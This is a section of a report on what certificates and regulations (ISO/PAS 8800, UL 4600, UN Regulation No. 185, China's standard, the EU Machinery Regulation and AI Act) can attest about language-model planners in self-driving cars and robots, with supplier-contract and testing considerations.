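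Distillation restores some of the control that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the developer has, because the developer chooses the scenes the small model learns from. People can check the large model's answers on those scenes before training begins, for instance whether it correctly identified whom a police officer was waving at. Without this check, the small model will learn the large one's mistakes. The developer also has to test the small model from scratch, because distillation may lose some of the general knowledge that made the large model attractive.

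### What an integrator could demand

An integrator that still wants to use a supplier's model can make up for part of the missing control by contract.

| Demand | What it should include | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen version | The weights, the built-in instructions, the safety filters and the software that runs the model | Errors in the frozen version stay until someone replaces it |
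| Notice of changes | A description of each change, early enough to repeat the tests | The integrator still has to find out what the change does in the car |
| Evaluation records | Full results, including failures, and the exact version tested | Most of the supplier's tests concern other uses |
| Access for assessors | Confidential access to training records, incident reports and staff | Nobody can read through all the training data |

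The frozen version should include the safety filters, because a service can refuse a request before it reaches the model. A new filter could cause another "Sorry" at a junction even if the model hasn't changed. Freezing is also harder to sustain for a car than for an office program, because cars stay on the road for well over a decade and laboratories often withdraw models from their servers after a few years. The integrator needs either a copy of the weights or a contract that guarantees it continued service while it prepares a replacement.

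A model with openly published weights meets the first demand more easily. Nobody can change the integrator's copy without its knowledge, and the integrator can train the model further. PlusAI is exploring this approach with Alpamayo, which NVIDIA publishes openly. But having the weights doesn't give the integrator the training data or the evaluation records.

ISO/PAS 8800 provides a basis for demanding evaluation records. As Hawkins summarises it, developers of an AI system must report its known insufficiencies, and the parts of the input space where they occur, to the people responsible for the surrounding system. A contract could extend this duty to the laboratory, which would then have to report, for instance, that the model often confuses left and right in mirrored images. Assessors with access to the training records could also search them for the integrator's test scenes, which would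 settle some of the doubt about independence.

A laboratory might not accept such terms. A carmaker would bring it little business compared with a service used by hundreds of millions of people, and the laboratory may not want to share responsibility for crashes.

### Comparison with safety elements out of context

Carmakers have long bought components that suppliers developed without a particular car in mind. Under ISO 26262, such a component is a safety element out of context (SEooC). A microcontroller is a typical example. The supplier makes assumptions about how customers will use the chip, derives safety requirements from them and develops the chip to meet those requirements. It documents the assumptions, often in a safety manual, and the integrator checks each one against the real vehicle. If an assumption doesn't hold, either the vehicle or the chip has to change. When a supplier instead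 develops a part for a specific vehicle, the supplier and its customer sign a development interface agreement that lists who does which safety task.

McDermid and colleagues compare evaluations of general-purpose AI models with this practice. The comparison holds for technical assumptions. A model supplier can state the image format, the hardware and the longest permitted input, and an integrator can check these assumptions as it would for a chip.

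The comparison with a microcontroller breaks down because a planner's most important failures depend on the scene. A microcontroller has a limited set of failures, such as a corrupted memory cell, and its supplier can test the protection against them without knowing where the car will drive. To treat a planner's model as an SEooC, the model's developer would have to assume a safety requirement such as "correctly identify whom a traffic officer is addressing in 999 of 1,000 urban scenes", and then collect evidence for it. That is much of the work of a supplier of driving systems. A company that already builds models for driving is better placed to do it than one that sells a general assistant.

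*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) recommends that developers in many safety-critical settings avoid general-purpose AI and build simpler models that suit the methods of systems engineering. This is good advice for Talk2Drive, which only has to choose from a short list of scripts. It is less convincing for a planner that must handle scenes nobody listed in advance, because a simpler model would lack the knowledge those scenes require.

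If an integrator uses an outside model, the division of duties has to work after a failure as well as before the sale. Suppose cars in one city begin to misread traffic officers. The integrator will notice first, because it has the recordings, but it may be that only the supplier can retrain the model, which could take months. In the meantime, the integrator needs measures that don't depend on the supplier, such as excluding police-controlled junctions from the operational design domain or restoring an earlier version. When the corrected model arrives, the car needs a new approval before it returns to the road because, according to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires one for any modified AI system.

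## What a certificate could attest under current standards and law

How much we can learn about a planner from such an approval depends on what the approver examined. An assessor can confirm that the developer followed a process, that the product meets stated requirements, or that the safety case is sound. In the example of the police officer at the red light, each of these would support a different statement.

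| What the certificate attests | What the assessor might have checked | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A process | The company has a procedure for finding scenes in which officers direct traffic, and follows it | Whether the planner reads the gestures correctly |
| A product that meets requirements | The car waited in every staged scene that a written test prescribes | How it behaves with other officers, junctions and gestures |
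| A sound safety case | The argument about officers is complete and the evidence supports it | Whether the developer and the assessor overlooked the same thing |

An auditor can certify a development process without testing a vehicle. Such a certificate is weak evidence about a trained model, because the same process can produce models that behave very differently, as it did with four versions of the robot model SmolVLA. An audit of their training would have found no difference between them. A process that required testing every version before release would have revealed the differences in behavior, so the certificate's value depends largely on which tests the process requires.

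### What the road-vehicle regimes ask for

Four regimes cover automated driving as a whole, and none of them mentions language models in its main requirements.

| Regime | Force | Safety case | Tests | Audit or assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Required, with long lists of topics to address | No fixed tests or pass marks | Independent assessment of the safety case |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Voluntary guidance | Advice on arguing that the system is safe | Simulation, track and road | Left to the developer and its customers |
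| UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding where countries apply it, once in force | Required | Simulation, track and road, plus checks by the authority | Audit of safety management, review of the safety case |
| China's national standard | Mandatory from 1 July 2027 | Safety assurance over the whole life cycle | Simulation, field and road, with standardised scenarios | State control of market access |

UL 4600 is the closest thing to a standard for certifying a safety case. The US standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, with Koopman as its main author. Because it does not require any particular technology, an assessor could apply it to a language-model planner today. The certificate would mean that the developer's argument addressed the required topics and convinced the assessor. However, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), UL 4600, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS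 8800 remain difficult to apply consistently to complex, data-driven AI. One competent assessor might therefore accept an argument about gestures that another rejects.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, builds on the two older ISO standards and guides developers of Level 3 and Level 4 systems through design, verification and validation. An assessor could confirm that a company followed it, which would attest to the company's process.

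### The UN rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments negotiate vehicle rules, adopted two closely related texts in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for the parties to a separate agreement, among them the United States and China, and each party decides how to put it into national law.

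Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notification by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, later than the "about a month" that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported as probable. It covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

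Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, show that their test environments are credible, record safety-relevant data and monitor vehicles after release. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of an index of UN vehicle-regulation documents, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, found no quantitative performance requirements. One qualitative requirement was that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". No finite number of tests can establish that a system meets this requirement, so the manufacturer has to argue that it does.

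The authority can ask for demonstrations and further tests. A planner with a high failure rate could still complete ten staged runs at the red light without an error. Tests of this size can expose a false claim in the safety case, but they can't replace the manufacturer's own evidence.

The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. In comments on the draft, Consumer Reports (2026) called this comparison insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. The objection is stronger for misjudgements than for ordinary crashes, because nobody knows how often careful drivers misread a police officer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance that the World Forum is due to adopt in March 2027 treats the careful driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. The guidance adds no obligations.

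Consumer Reports also warned that a safety case can become a documentation exercise if nobody outside the company examines it. The UN rules provide for outside review, but reviewers will need to understand the planner well enough to find what is missing from the argument. The United Kingdom also identified gaps in UN Regulation No. 185 in a September 2026 paper, which lists requirements with no matching assessment provision and assessment provisions with no matching requirement.

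### Whether the UN rules reach the planner

Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, calls the regulation technology neutral in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). So does CLEPA, the suppliers' association whose experts helped draft it, in *Shaping the standard* (2026). The rules therefore cover a language-model planner as part of the driving system, even though they don't name it. If the planner misreads the officer, the manufacturer can't argue that the regulation covers only perception.

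Governments are already discussing whether neutrality is enough. In October 2026 Japan proposed a review of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision. GlobalAutoRegs summarises Japan's concerns as limited insight into how the model decides, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. Japan wants to identify the issues first, then discuss requirements specific to such systems, and then amend the text. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

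The same group's work list includes "priority vehicles and road safety agents". Police officers would fit naturally under that heading. Until the group agrees on more specific requirements, a manufacturer's duty to interpret an officer correctly follows from general ones, such as obeying traffic rules and avoiding collisions.

The Netherlands has suggested shifting the emphasis from the product to the process, with an AI management system that would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Model updates would then not each need a new approval. This would greatly help a developer that improves its planner every month, but ISO/PAS 8800 requires a new approval for a modified AI system for good reason. The Dutch idea is defensible if the audited process forces the developer to repeat the relevant tests and stop any release that fails them. If the audit only confirms that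 a procedure exists, the planner in the car will gradually diverge from the one that was approved.

The United Kingdom and its approval authority are also considering whether a supplier could obtain approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. Authorities would then not have to repeat the same assessment for every car that uses the system. The British paper lists possible drawbacks, including suppliers that withhold information and unclear legal responsibility. Such an approval would suit a company that sells a complete driving system, but it would do little for an AI laboratory that supplies only the language model, because the requirements concern how the system drives.

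Monitoring after release applies to every kind of planner, but it detects some errors better than others. The European Commission tested possible warning indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Such indicators might detect a car that pulls out in front of traffic, but they would miss one that drives slowly through a fire cordon.

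### The European Union and the United States

The EU acted before the UN with Regulation 2022/1426, which sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. The recitals describe parameters for traffic scenarios, criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and validation results, and a duty to report data from use. An authority therefore examines the manufacturer's safety management and judges its safety argument and tests. Approval covers the complete driving system, so an authority could refuse it because of the planner but does not issue a separate verdict on the planner.

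In the United States, a driverless car's self-certification can be valid without covering its planner's decisions, because no federal safety standard yet applies to automated driving. Sidley points out that federal law requires the standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. It says the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether the draft would conflict with existing US standards. NHTSA has since begun to update its voluntary guidance instead. The topics it proposed in July 2026 include safety cases, work zones and interactions with emergency responders, and the comment period runs until July 2027. Guidance could give developers a shared description of what a good safety case contains, but a manufacturer could ignore it and still certify its cars.

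### China's mandatory standard and a planned international one

China published its mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving systems in August 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 for vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems and excludes automated parking, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), which cites the industry ministry. The system must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver (China Daily, *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled*, 2026). If the driver of a Level 3 vehicle does not respond to a takeover request, the vehicle must perform a manoeuvre that minimises the risk.

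In Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the ministry presents the standard as more detailed than the UN text it builds on. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) mentions one addition, a set of standardised test scenarios. These provide a product test with comparable results across manufacturers, which the UN rules mostly lack. However, developers can train for a known scenario. A planner that has practised with one officer, in one uniform, at one junction may pass without having learned to tell who a gesture is meant for. Regulators could reduce this problem by varying the details and keeping some of them secret.

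The standard starts at Level 3, so it does not cover most of the language-model planners now on Chinese roads, such as XPeng's, which is a Level 2 system. Level 2 systems were in 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars sold in China in the first half of 2026. Chinese regulators have introduced other standards for them this year, but a certificate for a Level 2 car can be based on the assumption that the driver will correct the planner. The developer would need a different argument to certify the same model without that driver.

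China also wants to lead in writing more specific international rules. In September 2026 its standards administration approved a project on automotive AI safety, with joint leaders from China and the United States and experts from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* reports that existing international standards offer only general principles and lack detailed rules for automated driving. The project leaders want to turn those principles into measurable indicators, such as Li Bo's incident limit, and into requirements for system architecture, model design, hardware and data. They mention the poor interpretability and inherent uncertainty of large models.

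Their complaint is largely fair. ISO/PAS 8800 directs developers to set requirements and collect evidence but does not specify how many misread gestures are too many. An indicator would help assessors reach the same verdict, but it would still need a definition of a misread gesture. A number that is easy to measure, such as the system's failures per hour, could also draw attention away from rare situations in which the system misjudges what people mean. Approval by a national administration is also only the start of the work.

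### Machines and industrial robots

Certificates are more common for robots and machinery, and usually narrower in scope. Under IEC 61508, an assessor typically certifies that a component, such as a safety controller, is suitable for safety functions up to a given integrity level. The specialists Ladkin knew saw no way for a deep neural network to meet the standard's software requirements, so a developer would seek a certificate for the guard but not for the planner.

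ISO 10218, revised in 2025, follows similar logic for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the people nearby. An assessor can check that the robot stops when someone enters its area, or that it stays below limits on speed and force. These functions work whatever the planner commands. But if a worker asks for a ruler and the planner picks up a knife, the robot could hand it over blade first without exceeding either limit. The risk assessment in the second part should cover sharp tools, but it can do so reliably only if somebody lists the objects within reach, which gets harder the more freely a language model may choose its task.

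The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive from 20 January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the product and declares that it conforms. An outside body must take part in the assessment if machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function. A learned detector that stops a robot when a person approaches might fall under this rule. A planner backed by conventional safety functions probably would not, because the planner itself doesn't ensure safety. It is also debatable whether a model whose weights don't change after sale counts as self-evolving.

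The regulation's second requirement suits planners better. It forbids control systems with self-evolving behaviour from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. An engineer can enforce the movement space with a fence or a position monitor. For the task, the manufacturer would have to define what the robot may do in terms that somebody can check, and "help the workers in this hall" would be too vague.

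ISO and IEC's draft series TS 22440 is meant to fill part of the gap between AI and functional safety. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance on the same three uses of AI that TR 5469 distinguishes. It applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, so language models are not excluded. The third part, which contains examples, reached stage 30.60 on 11 April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the vote on the committee draft, and it still needs revision and further approval before publication. Even after publication, a developer could not get a certificate for following the examples alone, because the requirements are in the first part. TR 5469's class III, for which no adequate methods are known, may still exclude the planner itself.

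### Aviation

Aviation authorities have gone further in describing how to assure machine learning, but for a narrower range of uses. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. The guidance leaves more autonomous systems for later. It excludes models that continue to learn in service, as well as reinforcement learning, which NVIDIA used for its Alpamayo models. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have focused their joint work, ARP6983/ED-324, on models that finish learning before certification and have a defined function with traceable data. That description fits a small network that recognises a runway well, but not a general language model that decides what an aircraft should do next.

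### The EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to vehicle type approval, although people often assume, as *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* does, that a self-driving car in Europe must meet all of them. Instead, the Act obliges the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. A carmaker therefore can't obtain approval for a planner by meeting the AI Act, and an authority would apply the Act's requirements on risk management or data only once they appear in vehicle law.

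As adopted in 2024, the Act treated machinery differently and applied its high-risk duties directly to certain AI safety components. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. A robot manufacturer will therefore have to comply with the Machinery Regulation well before any high-risk duty under the AI Act could affect its products. The delay gives standards writers more time but does not lower the safety requirements machines already have to meet.

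### Certificates issued so far

No company appears to have published a certificate for the driving decisions of a language-model planner. Suppliers do hold certificates for the processes and systems around the planner. In January 2025, NVIDIA announced that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified its engineering processes for automotive chips, platforms and software under a cybersecurity standard. It also announced that TÜV Rheinland had assessed its driving software against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems. Both announcements came before NVIDIA published Alpamayo R1, so neither is evidence about that model's driving decisions.

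A buyer who reads "certified" in a brochure should look for the scope on the certificate itself.

| Scope | What the certificate can support | What it means at the red light |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The hardware detects or tolerates faults | The chip correctly computes the planner's wrong decision |
| Operating system | Programs run on time and don't interfere with each other | The wrong decision reaches the steering without delay |
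| Development process | The company works by defined rules | Somebody should have looked for scenes with officers |
| Driving decisions | The planner stays within a stated error limit under stated conditions | The misread signal counts against the limit |

Inspection companies know that the last row is the difficult one. Shu (2026) reports in *Rethinking road safety* that Irene Chuang, a manager at TÜV Rheinland Taiwan, thinks traditional testing rules are no longer enough now that AI is moving into steering and braking.

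Whole-vehicle approvals come closer to assessing driving decisions. China granted conditional approval to its first Level 3 passenger cars in 2025, and authorities that apply Regulation No. 185 will be able to approve vehicles with any type of planner. But such an approval covers the planner together with its sensors, guard and fallback manoeuvres. If the car waits at the red light during the approval test, the authority may not know whether the planner interpreted the officer correctly or the guard stopped the car from pulling out.
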